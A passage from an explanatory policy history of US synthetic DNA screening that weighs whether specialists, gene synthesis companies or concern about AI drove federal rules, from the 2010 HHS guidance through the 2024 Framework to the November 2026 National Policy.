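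Some states took up the issue in the meantime. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required gene synthesis companies to obtain certification or face fines of up to $1,000 a day, and limited state-supported buyers to certified firms. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who in 2010 had welcomed the HHS guidance and urged the government to resist calls for anything stricter, testified for the bill. At least one prominent specialist had therefore come to support a mandate. The Maryland Tech Council, a business association, opposed the bill, arguing that screening needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws. The sponsors withdrew the bill.

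California passed a milder law in 2022. It requires the California State University system to write purchasing guidance that favours providers with safeguards, and to consider adopting the consortium's screening criteria. Legislators thus adopted the specialists' idea of using public purchasing power.

### Advocates and funders in the 2020s

By 2020 more organisations supported the specialists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the World Economic Forum convened a group of public- and private-sector experts, which called for a single international screening system that new companies could afford to use. NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* repeats Carter and Friedman's warning that voluntary screening was getting harder for companies to afford. The free software that IBBIS launched in 2024 grew out of the group's proposal. After the 2024 Framework appeared, the Johns Hopkins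 centre ran the website that explained to companies how to comply and listed those that had attested, and federally funded researchers relied on that list to find companies they could buy from.

Congress created the temporary National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to study the field and advise lawmakers. In April 2024 the commission's staff complained in *Gene Synthesis Security* that the government's role had remained "largely advisory". They expected screening to catch accidental orders and unsophisticated attackers, but not a capable state or group that could make its own DNA. They dated the debate to the 2007 options study and drew on NTI's work, so the specialists were partly citing one another.

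Two months later, in *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), the staff proposed that Congress designate a body to oversee the whole system. Any provider that was based in the United States or shipped there would have to meet baseline standards. The government and the companies would hold joint exercises to check compliance, because the staff did not think a signed statement was enough. Both papers were staff work and did not bind the commissioners. The commission's final report of April 2025 also included recommendations on screening.

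Philanthropy paid for much of this thinking. Sloan funded the 2007 and 2015 studies, both published before any federal funding condition existed. More recently Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that supports biosecurity projects, contributed to the DNA strategy that IFP published in June 2026. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe that strategy as one that "we published". The strategy defines victory as a situation in which, by 2030, more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble, and attackers would find it hard to learn which providers were lax.

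The day after the White House released its November 2026 policy, Sentinel's staff called it a big step towards their goal and thanked "champions inside and outside of government". The wording suggests they believe they helped bring the policy about, although an advocate's satisfaction is weak evidence of influence. The funding also affects how one should read claims of consensus. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that mandatory screening has wide support, but some of that support comes from organisations whose purpose is to build it. However, Sentinel's staff say they would give screening a lower priority if technical change made it less effective, which a group committed to screening regardless of how well it worked would be unlikely to volunteer.

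### A count of actions and a model to explain it

Mehta and Hopkins give the fullest explanation of why screening rose on the federal agenda. They count 3 federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018, or about one every four years, and 18 from 2022 to early 2026, or about five a year.

The count gives a letter the same weight as an executive order. The 18 items are three executive orders, five bills, two letters from members of Congress, the 2024 Framework, and seven strategies, reports and agency publications. Two of the bills are the same proposal in successive Congresses, and two of the reports come from the commission on biotechnology, so the table counts some of the specialists' advice as government action. It also omits the revised HHS guidance of 2023, which mattered more to companies than most of the items it includes.

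There is still a rise, though a smaller one, under a stricter count of only the documents that set out how to screen or directed someone to act on screening. The first period then has only the 2010 guidance, while the second has the 2023 guidance, the 2024 Framework, and the executive orders of 2023 and 2025.

Mehta and Hopkins explain it using the work of the political scientist John Kingdon, who asked in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments suddenly take up issues they have long ignored. Kingdon described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, crises and new information persuade officials that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists in and around government work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants one. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in public mood and the demands of organised interests.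 When the three meet, a "policy window" opens for a while, and people with a proposal ready can attach it to whatever problem has officials' attention.

The model fits the specialists' account well. They had a proposal ready from 2006 but had to wait for a problem urgent enough to get it adopted. Mehta and Hopkins place the reconstruction of viruses, the coronavirus pandemic and AI in the problem stream. In the politics stream they put US intelligence assessments that other countries had active biological weapons programmes, several national biodefence strategies, and the companies' support for regulation. On this view, the companies did not originate the policy, but their support made it easy for politicians to adopt because the regulated firms were not opposing it.

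But Mehta and Hopkins begin their account of the policy stream with the industry's voluntary protocols, which "gave way to" federal guidance and executive orders. The companies therefore appear in two of the three streams, first because they developed the early solution and again because they supported it. The model also cannot show who mattered most. Events are easy to sort into streams after a window has opened, and a historian who believed that the companies had led could sort the same events just as neatly.

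Mehta and Hopkins also have a stake in the subject. Both work at the Johns Hopkins centre, which has argued for mandatory screening, and they cite confidential conversations with leaders of the companies' consortium.

### The same people on both sides

Specialists often cannot be told apart from industry, although both accounts depend on the distinction. The 2007 options study had a core group of 18 people, including its four authors. Mulligan and Church were also members, as were Craig Venter, whose institute was then trying to build a bacterium with a synthetic genome, and Paula Olsiewski, the Sloan officer responsible for the grant. Tara O'Toole represented the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Biosecurity, the forerunner of the Johns Hopkins centre. Government observers, most of them federal members of the NSABB, attended the workshops. The last workshop, on policy options, took place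 less than five months before Relman presented his group's recommendations.

Church and Drew Endy, the MIT engineer who co-directed the study, had helped to found Codon Devices, one of the seven companies in the 2006 consortium. In June 2007, the month the White House convened its interagency group, they published an article on DNA synthesis and security in *Nature Biotechnology*. Their co-authors included Mulligan, Ralf Wagner of GeneArt and Scott Steele, who had represented the Justice Department on Relman's working group.

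The pattern continued with a younger generation. In 2024 an IGSC working group became the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which develops standards for deciding what to flag. Tessa Alexanian, who built the free screening software at the non-profit IBBIS, co-wrote the new consortium's roadmap. She has also published research on screening with James Diggans of Twist, the IGSC's chair, and has advised on what the funder Sentinel calls "numerous major policy efforts". In November 2026 she took over Sentinel's DNA security programme.

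Even the history comes from people who took part in it. Gerald Epstein co-wrote both the 2007 study and the 2026 review, and Jonathan Tucker, who wrote the *Issues in Science and Technology* article, was in the same core group. Their involvement doesn't necessarily make them unreliable. Epstein had reason to credit the specialists with starting the effort, so the 2026 review's concession that "private entities" took the first steps is more believable.

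Because the membership lists overlap so much, disagreements are a better guide to influence, and there were few. The specialists and Blue Heron both wanted a requirement in 2006, but officials refused. Church wanted to license machines, and the options study retained the idea, but it was never adopted. In Maryland, a specialist and a business association took opposite sides on a bill that failed, though the association represented technology firms in general, not DNA companies specifically. The specialists succeeded mainly where the companies were willing and officials did not have to compel anyone.

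The funding condition is the hardest to explain under either account. Specialists and companies had both suggested it by 2010, but no White House adopted it until 2023, when an executive order on artificial intelligence called for it.

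## The case that concern about AI made screening the default

The third account starts from the fact that the funding condition finally came in an order about artificial intelligence. On this view, officials who worked on AI wanted to do something about biological weapons, and DNA screening, which others had already designed, was the one measure ready for use. Concern about AI then made screening the standard response.

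### A letter about AI models

On 18 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Representative Anna Eshoo of California wrote to the president's national security adviser and the White House science office (OSTP). According to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI*, she urged them to address the risks AI posed to biosecurity. She argued that developers could cause harm by releasing models without safeguards, and that someone could easily redirect a model built for drug discovery to design lethal molecules.

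Mehta and Hopkins count this letter among federal actions on DNA screening. But DataGuidance's summary describes Eshoo's complaint as being about how companies release AI models, and does not mention DNA orders. The drug discovery example does not clearly support screening either, because many drugs are small chemicals made without DNA, and checking gene orders would not stop a lethal version of one.

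Nine months later, Eshoo, who had already warned publicly about the danger of AI models, joined Senator Ed Markey in introducing a bill to regulate gene synthesis companies. This sequence fits the third account, but it does not show that her concern about AI led to the bill, since specialists had been proposing a screening rule to Congress for years.

### What the 2023 order assigned

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.4 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with part (a) on AI models and part (b) on synthetic DNA and RNA. The stated reason for part (b) is the risk of misuse, "which could be substantially increased by AI's capabilities in this area" (Federal Register, 2023).

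| Part | Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Department of Homeland Security | Evaluate how AI could help people make these weapons, and send the president recommendations on overseeing models | 180 days |
| (a) | Department of Defense | Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, including models trained on biological data | Contract within 120 days |
| (b) | OSTP | Establish a screening framework, with criteria for identifying risky sequences and methods for verifying that screening works | 180 days |
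| (b) | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Start work with industry on specifications, the management of sequence databases, technical guides and ways to assess compliance | 180 days |
| (b) | Agencies that fund life science | Require grantees to buy from providers that follow the framework | 180 days after the framework |
| (b) | Department of Homeland Security | Develop stress tests of screening, then report on the results every year | 180 days after the framework |

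The difference between the two parts is good evidence for the third account. Officials first had to find out which types of AI models were dangerous and what should be done about them, but they could begin writing rules on DNA. Biden told OSTP to build on existing government guidance where appropriate, and HHS had finished revising its guidance that same month.

CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, said in its blog post *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* that the DNA provisions "might be surprising" in an order about AI. It welcomed them as a safeguard that experts had recommended for nearly two decades, but noted that a funding condition would not reach a lone attacker who took no federal money, and that AI's effect on biological risk was still unclear. The government was therefore acting on DNA while still studying the danger that supposedly justified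 this.

Biden's order also required developers of large AI models to report to the government, as CSET explains, and the threshold was lower for models trained on biological data. The DNA section added a duty for gene synthesis companies and left these reporting requirements in place.

The government also issued the funding condition before it had the means to test it. NIST announced in February 2024 that it would work with a non-profit research consortium on safety tools. But Epstein and colleagues report that when President Trump rescinded Biden's order, NIST had not produced its specifications and guides, and Homeland Security had not produced its stress tests. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* gives the date of the rescission as 20 January 2025. The 2024 Framework relied instead on signed statements, which Biden's order had suggested as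 one way for grantees to show compliance.

Specialists quickly made use of the attention. In November 2023 Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified at a Senate hearing on AI in health care. The first recommendation in the centre's written testimony, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, was that Congress let HHS require every buyer of synthetic DNA to use a provider that screens, regardless of who funded the research. In April 2024 a bipartisan group in Congress, led by Representative Julia Brownley, wrote to OSTP in support of the screening provisions.

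This makes the third account hard to separate from the second. Officials worried about AI may have looked for a biosecurity measure, or biosecurity specialists may have seen that concern about AI could help win support for a measure they already wanted. Both probably happened, and either would have led to the same section of the order.

### The protein designers' pledge

Scientists who build AI tools for biology also turned to the DNA companies. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety, which led to a public pledge released in March 2024. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reported that more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed, and the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* later put the number above 170. The signers included the institute's director,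 David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The signers promised to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that follow "industry-standard biosecurity screening practices". DailyAI's *Researchers create voluntary safety rules for AI protein design* (2024) explained that DNA purchases matter because a protein designed on a computer becomes a physical molecule only after someone makes the DNA for it. Under the term "industry-standard", synthesis companies decided what counted as adequate screening. A laboratory that already bought from an IGSC member could sign without changing its supplier.

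The pledge was voluntary, and its organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce it. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science* that Inglesby co-wrote, called it a crucial first step that was "necessary but insufficient", because society does not rely on voluntary ethical agreements alone. According to the article, signers not only supported their suppliers' duties but also promised to develop ways of evaluating models for dangerous capabilities and to run those evaluations before releasing a model.

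Two months before the pledge, Baker and George Church, who had proposed universal screening in 2004, explained why AI might require more than screening. In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, Baker and Church (2024) warned that a newly designed protein may have little or no resemblance to any natural one, so software that looks for similarities could miss it. They wanted synthesis machines to check every new sequence and a log of everything synthesized, with encryption to protect trade secrets. Investigators could use the log to trace the DNA of a new biological threat to its source.

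With the log, AI changed both what people asked of the DNA companies and how urgently they asked. Twist Bioscience's *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a summary on the gene maker's own website, reports that experts at a follow-up workshop in January 2025 also recommended making screening "AI-resilient" and wanted to assess the risks and benefits of the design tools.

### Screening in the AI Action Plan

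Trump's rescission of Biden's order could have ended the link between AI and screening. In May 2025, Trump called for a new screening framework in an order on dangerous biological research. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), again directs OSTP to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same three adjectives Biden had used.

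Meanwhile, the administration had asked for comments on the AI Action Plan it was preparing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Response to RFI* put a stronger screening framework first among its priorities and called DNA synthesis a bottleneck between digital designs and "biological reality". Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (2025) asked for both screening and testing of AI models. Screening had also gained a new kind of advocate in Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group. Weathers (2025) lobbied OSTP on the group's behalf two weeks before the plan appeared, and *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* praised Trump's May order for putting "America First".

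The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the plan would require institutions with federal research funding to use synthesis providers and machines with robust sequence screening and customer checks. The government would enforce this requirement instead of accepting voluntary attestations. OSTP would also convene officials and companies to create a way for providers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers.

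Melissa Hopkins, who co-wrote the article that attributes screening's rise to a policy window, welcomed the first provision as one of the Johns Hopkins centre's main recommendations. But she pointed out that its funding and enforcement elements mirrored the May order. On those points, the AI plan endorsed what the president had already ordered for other reasons.

Hopkins argued that a new data-sharing mechanism should catch suspicious customers and split orders, in which a buyer gets fragments of a dangerous sequence from different companies. A third party would run a database of reports from providers, but no provider would see what customers had ordered from its competitors. NIST could accredit the third party, and Congress would probably have to provide the funding.

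In 2004 and 2005, Church and John Mulligan of Blue Heron had proposed similar ways to spot related orders. The idea gained White House support more than twenty years later, through an AI plan.

### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, researchers, executives and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) names the main organisers as the Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the DNA supply chain strategy, and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another Washington think tank that works on technology policy.

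The signers of FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a critic of inflated claims about AI, also signed.

The signers from DNA companies included Twist's chief executive, Emily Leproust, and three of her colleagues. One of them, James Diggans, is also listed as chair of the IGSC's board. Jason Gammack and two other Ansa executives signed, as did Sridhar Govindarajan, ATUM's chief technology officer. The heads of Ribbon Bio and Azenta Life Sciences are listed among the additional signers.

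Several large providers are missing from the list. Of the five firms that founded the IGSC, only ATUM, then called DNA2.0, has an executive on it. One bioinformatics scientist from Integrated DNA Technologies signed, and no signatory listed an affiliation with GenScript, GeneArt or Blue Heron. Companies can support a law without signing a letter, but the list is evidence of support only from some gene makers, most prominently Twist and Ansa, and not from the whole industry.

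The signers wanted Congress, during its current session, to require synthesis providers and the makers of synthesis machines to check requests for sequences of concern and verify that customers were legitimate. They also wanted these companies to keep records of orders and sequence data, even for sequences that looked harmless on their own, so that investigators could trace a threat that had escaped screening. In the meantime, they wanted states to consider their own requirements based on "existing federal and industry guidelines". If legislators took that advice, state law would draw partly on the consortium's protocol.

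The recordkeeping request resembles Baker and Church's log, and Baker signed the letter. For many providers, it would go further than the 2023 HHS guidance, which recommended keeping information about orders that contained sequences of concern. The signers acknowledged that many of the largest companies already recorded their orders voluntarily.

The letter is restrained about AI. The signers wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but saw a real possibility that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. They added that "support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI".

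Taken literally, that sentence contradicts the third account. But the organisers needed wording that both the head of OpenAI and a well-known AI sceptic could sign, so it may reflect the coalition more than the history. Diggans's explanation is slightly more informative. In a comment to *Wired* quoted by Quartz (2026), Diggans said that anyone able to synthesize DNA should understand "what you're making and who you're making it for", a reason Mulligan could also have given in 2005.

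Three weeks after the letter, Ossoff (2026), a senator from Georgia, quoted it in his own letter to OSTP director Michael Kratsios. Trump had given OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 Framework, and Ossoff pointed out that more than 400 had passed. He asked when the new version would appear and whether the government should regulate AI in biology. The White House released the replacement that November, about fifteen months late. Concern about AI had given critics a better reason to complain about the delay, but it had not persuaded officials to meet the deadline.

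### Who gains, and who carries the duty

The AI executives were famous allies for the DNA companies in a campaign for a mandate that some providers already had commercial reasons to want. Specialists gained new places to repeat an old proposal, in hearings and documents about AI. Politicians could support a measure that GEN described as "both pro-AI and pro-safety". Ben Brooks, a researcher who signed the letter, described the signers as "unusual bedfellows" and the issue as "important and tractable" in a post reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

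A skeptic could suspect that AI executives support screening partly because it addresses a worry about their products at another industry's expense. If an AI model helps someone design a pathogen, screening makes a DNA company responsible for catching the order, while the model's developer doesn't have to install anything or turn away customers. This is a hypothesis about motives, and there is no direct evidence for it.

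Federal policy is at least compatible with the view that concern about AI made screening the default. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the November 2026 policy puts compliance duties on DNA suppliers and their customers and "not necessarily" on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. The White House's separate July 2026 policy on high-risk research leaves purely computational work unrestricted unless it involves an entity of concern, such as one from a country the government distrusts. Officials will monitor AI in biology through an interagency group. Some supporters have presented this light regulation of AI as an advantage. In *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, published by Representative Brownley's office, Jassi Pannu, then at the Institute for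 Progress, praised screening as a check on AI and biotechnology risks "without bottlenecking innovation".

The same division has an innocent explanation. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone still has to synthesize an AI-generated design before anyone can learn whether it works. A government that wanted to intervene at that step would put the duty on DNA companies even if AI developers had never lobbied.

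Some signers also support duties for AI developers. In the same month as the letter, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. These rules would bind Anthropic itself, so the proposal is a fairly strong reply to the charge of shifting the burden. OpenAI's reply is weaker because the Congressional Research Service describes only the company's own measures. OpenAI published a framework for managing biological and other risks in May 2026 and has offered up to $50,000 to people who can defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

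The specialists who promoted screening to Congress have not treated it as a substitute for controls on AI models. When Pannu (2025) testified about AI to a House committee that December, a law on DNA synthesis was one of five requests. The first was to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI systems, define the small group of biological AI models that pose risks to society. Two years earlier, Inglesby had put DNA screening first.

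By late 2026 Congress had neither required screening across the whole market nor given any agency broad authority to regulate AI. The executive branch had imposed a screening condition on DNA purchases by federally funded buyers, but its AI Action Plan only had federal evaluators test advanced models in partnership with their developers. That outcome fits the suspicious reading, but it also fits the simpler view that the government found it easier to attach a condition to grants than to regulate a new industry.

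### What the dates allow

Evidence from before 2022 weakens the third account. When HHS resumed the 2018 review of its guidance in August 2020, it asked the public 25 questions on topics such as the guidance's scope, screening methods, customers and costs. Epstein and colleagues do not list AI among the topics. Respondents wanted HHS to cover oligos and look beyond select agents, and some considered benchtop machines a serious threat.

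HHS published a draft on 29 April 2022, almost six months before Eshoo's letter. It covered RNA and single-stranded DNA, usually down to 50 bases, and applied to makers of synthesis machines and users of synthetic DNA. It defined sequences of concern by their contribution to disease or toxicity, whether or not they came from a regulated organism. These were the largest changes to the government's advice since 2010, and officials proposed them before AI became the usual reason for screening.

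Mehta and Hopkins's list of federal actions also suggests that concern about AI was not the only reason screening reached the policy agenda. Of the 18 actions they count from 2022 onward, four have AI in their titles: Eshoo's letter, Biden's order, a NIST announcement and a Homeland Security plan. Two more, the 2024 Framework and Brownley's letter, followed directly from Biden's order. The other 12 include bills on gene synthesis, biodefence plans and Trump's order on biological research. Titles are a crude measure, because some of the support for a bill about DNA may come from fears about AI, and the list omits the AI Action Plan.

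Concern about AI had its clearest effect on screening in October 2023. The final guidance HHS issued that month was still voluntary, but by the end of the month Biden had directed agencies, in an order on AI, to make screening a condition of funding. Specialists had been asking for that since 2006. Another biological scare might eventually have led to the same requirement.

Linking screening to AI also made it more vulnerable. When Trump withdrew the AI order, the Framework's standing came into question, as Mehta and Hopkins point out, although Trump objected to Biden's approach to AI and not to DNA screening. Within four months he had ordered a replacement for the Framework under a different heading. Concern about AI had helped give screening legal force, but by 2025 a president could reject the AI order and still support screening.

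## Whose requests reached the text of US policy, 2010 to 2026

We can also test the three accounts by comparing what people asked the government to write with what it wrote. The federal government has issued four main policies on screening, in 2010, 2023, 2024 and 2026, and outsiders tried to influence each one. The companies got several things they are known to have wanted, usually years later and after other people had asked for the same things. They have not got a rule for the whole US market, which John Mulligan of Blue Heron requested in 2005 and the chief executives of Twist and Ansa requested in 2026.

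### What HHS accepted and refused in 2010

HHS published its draft guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, on 27 November 2009 and took comments for 60 days. It said it wanted to reduce the risk that "individuals with ill intent" would exploit commercial DNA synthesis, and proposed that companies screen double-stranded orders of at least 200 base pairs. HHS replied to the comments when it issued the final text on 12 October 2010. Epstein and colleagues summarise these replies, which give the government's decisions and its reasons for them.

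Some commenters wanted a list of approved buyers, which could have spared companies from repeatedly checking the same universities. HHS called the idea impractical because companies would have to share their customer lists and someone would have to update the approved list too often. Others wanted customers to be able to appeal refused orders. HHS rejected this because companies already reserve the right to refuse orders for many reasons. The guidance did not change that right, which the IGSC had claimed in its founding announcement.

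HHS was more willing to clarify its advice. Commenters had asked how a company should respond to a red flag, and whether it should distinguish the customer from the person who would use the DNA. The final guidance told companies to follow up every red flag and, when they did, to consider both the customer and the user, whom it called the "principal user". It also suggested ways to check a principal user who worked in a large organisation, and added the option of asking buyers with no institution or publications for references.

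Some commenters thought the 200-base-pair minimum was too short and wanted companies to screen only longer orders. Others said the number had no scientific basis. At a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 January 2010, scientists and policy specialists from universities, non-profits and industry suggested having no minimum at all, and a summary of the meeting went to HHS as a formal comment. HHS conceded that the number was arbitrary and advised companies to screen double-stranded orders of any length. But it kept 200 base pairs as the length of the shortest dangerous stretch that screening had to be able to find inside a longer order.

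HHS refused to extend the guidance to oligos. It cited the extra difficulty for oligo makers and pointed out that rebuilding a pathogen from oligos is harder than from gene-length DNA. It promised to keep watching the technology.

The last dispute was over how to compare sequences. Suppose an ordered gene is 96% identical to a gene from a select agent and 97% identical to one from a harmless relative. The order passes under the "best match" rule because the harmless organism is closer. Some commenters wanted software to report every organism whose similarity exceeded a set percentage. A 90% threshold would stop this order. HHS refused because experts would have to review far more results, and because any threshold would have been arbitrary at the time. HHS also declined to supply a database of dangerous sequences.

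These last two refusals conflicted with the most detailed early request from a company. Mulligan had asked for an official list of sequences, a percentage of similarity for each, and a legal duty to check orders against them, but five years later HHS offered none of these.

Epstein and colleagues report that many people in the industry were nonetheless "relieved" to have a federal standard, although some complained that it was lower than the one companies already followed. Careful companies could meet a low standard with few changes, but their cheaper rivals were under little pressure from it to catch up. If the companies had been able to dictate the text, the careful ones would have had reason to ask for a stricter standard.

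### The comments behind the 2023 guidance

HHS reopened the subject on 26 August 2020 with 25 questions, including whether the guidance should cover more than select agents and double-stranded DNA, whether there were alternatives to the best-match method, and whether screening was an undue burden. HHS later published the replies and its own summary of them.

According to Epstein and colleagues, respondents broadly agreed that companies should screen every type of synthetic DNA and look for dangerous stretches of 40 to 50 base pairs instead of 200. They also wanted HHS to advise people who pass DNA on after buying it. Most preferred to keep the "best match" screening method. Some respondents warned that a wider scope would raise costs for companies that already complied and create more work for researchers.

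Respondents also suggested that the government provide official lists of trusted and restricted customers, a database of dangerous sequences, and a software connection that would give every company the same answer about a buyer or a gene. They said companies could not find enough biosecurity experts to judge screening results and proposed that HHS pay for training. They also asked HHS to specify which records to keep and how quickly a company would have to retrieve them.

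Epstein and colleagues sort the replies by theme and do not separate companies from other respondents, so their summary does not show whether this second set of requests, which would have saved companies money, came from the industry. It also does not show what the IGSC, Twist or Integrated DNA Technologies asked for, and "broad consensus" among respondents does not mean that the companies agreed. However, the IGSC had recommended screening pools of oligos in its own protocol three months before HHS asked about them, so at least some large companies were unlikely to oppose that change.

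The April 2022 draft included much of the wider scope that respondents had wanted. It set the usual minimum sequence length for screening at 50 bases, or 20 for orders of at least one micromole, a measure of the number of molecules. Many commenters praised the lower minimum and the promise of periodic review. Others found the definition of a sequence of concern ambiguous, asked for help in judging whether a customer was legitimate, and pointed out that makers of benchtop synthesizers would have to track each machine throughout its life. The draft gave no advice on how to track them.

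The final guidance of October 2023 dealt with several of these points:

- It set the minimum length at 50 nucleotides (a nucleotide is one letter of a DNA or RNA strand).
- It advised companies to consider whether a customer could join several short orders into something dangerous, which respondents had raised in 2020.
- It told manufacturers of benchtop machines to track their legitimate use, and explained how they could build screening and data logging into them.
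- A companion guide described seven cases of different customers ordering sequences of concern, and listed ways to check that a customer was legitimate.

HHS kept the best match method but encouraged companies to try better tools. It recommended that customers declare when an order contained a sequence of concern and send evidence of their legitimacy in advance, but it did not create a list of trusted customers. HHS also acknowledged that a complete database might not exist and encouraged "industry consortia" and others to keep working on one.

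HHS thus accepted most of the requests for companies to do more. When respondents asked the government to take over some of the screening work, HHS mostly gave them advice instead, so companies that wanted to share that work with the government got little of what they wanted.

### Self-attestation and the planned tightening

An interagency committee wrote the 2024 Framework, which turned much of this advice into a condition of federal research funding. The condition was to take effect on 26 April 2025. OSTP expected that other funders might adopt the same requirements.

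A university with a federal grant could lose access to that money if it bought from a company that did not follow the Framework, but companies could choose not to follow it and still sell to customers without federal funding. To keep its federally funded customers, a company had to screen orders, check the legitimacy of anyone buying sequences of concern or a synthesis machine, report suspicious purchases, protect its data and keep records for at least three years. The Framework also applied to cloud laboratories, contract research organisations and university facilities that made DNA for others.

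Providers attested to their own compliance with the framework. In its three-sentence *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, Molecular Assemblies states that it understands the rule, "self-attests" to following it and will update the statement if anything changes. The company doesn't name its screening software or give any test results. According to the compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a provider could choose commercial, free or in-house software and was supposed to apply NIST's standards "where available", but NIST had not yet produced them.

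The Framework required companies to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order until its second stage, due on 13 October 2026, when they would have to check every stretch of 50. A 120-nucleotide piece of a toxin gene surrounded by harmless DNA never fills a stretch of 200, but it contains 71 stretches of 50. The change adds few stretches to check, raising the number of overlapping stretches in a 1,500-nucleotide gene from 1,301 to 1,451. From the same date, companies were also to look for short pieces that a customer could assemble from bulk or multiple orders, and to try to identify dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms.

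HHS had recommended the 50-nucleotide minimum in 2023, so the delay gave companies three years to lower their minimum from 200 nucleotides to 50 before they risked losing federally funded customers. Oligo makers had an obvious interest in the delay, but the published record does not show who asked for it.

The evidence that outsiders changed the text is stronger for the definition of a sequence of concern. The April 2024 version included any sequence found only in a regulated organism, even if it had no part in causing disease. Epstein and colleagues report that, after stakeholders objected, the September revision covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The Johns Hopkins guide instead says that harmless sequences still met the definition, but that each provider could choose to exempt them and remain compliant.

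Companies that used the narrower definition would have fewer harmless orders to review. Kevin Flyangolts, founder of the screening software firm Aclid and a signatory of the open letter that FAI helped to organise, co-wrote an article supporting that definition. The article came out in 2025, too late to be the feedback that persuaded officials, but it shows that someone who sold screening software supported the change. Several of his co-authors were biosecurity researchers, and their argument was about identifying danger more accurately.

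Meanwhile, the consortium published version 3 of its own protocol on 3 September 2024, partly to align it with the government's Framework and 2023 guidance. Its members also agreed not to sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers unless the resellers identified the final users and showed that those users complied with the rules.

### Eighteen months without a clear rule

Nine days after the funding condition was due to begin, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the Framework. The government missed that deadline and a second one, in November 2025, for a strategy to extend screening beyond federally funded research.

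Even the status of the old rule was unclear. ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, says the order gave an instruction to "revise or replace" the Framework, which could mean that it remained in force until that was done. Epstein and colleagues, however, describe it as rescinded. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* presents the order as a step forward because it told OSTP to add enforcement. But the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argues that the order created uncertainty "instead of strengthening oversight".

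Researchers were confused too. Some told Epstein and colleagues that the Framework had replaced the 2023 HHS guidance, so no guidance remained once the Framework ended. Epstein and colleagues thought the guidance probably still stood because nobody had explicitly withdrawn it, but it was voluntary. In June 2026 they suggested that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) might fill the gap through a review of its own biosafety rules. NIH distributes most federal money for life science research, so almost every company would probably have met whatever standard it set.

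The delay gave outsiders more time to make requests. EBRC (2025), whose members come from industry, universities and government, told OSTP that it "strongly supports" a common-sense approach to screening and offered its earlier work as a basis. Weathers, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted the rule to cover whole organisations and all federal research funding related to DNA synthesis. He also wanted Congress to put the funding condition into law, to avoid "policy whiplash" when a new president took office. The most prominent company request came in the open letter of June 2026, in which Leproust, Gammack and the other signatories asked Congress for a requirement that would apply regardless of who funded the buyer.

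The 13 October 2026 date for stricter screening came and went while OSTP was still working on the replacement.

### The 2026 National Policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. Like the Framework, it works through federal funding. Recipients of federal life science money, and the organisations they pass it to, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The main change is that a company can no longer qualify just by attesting that it complies.

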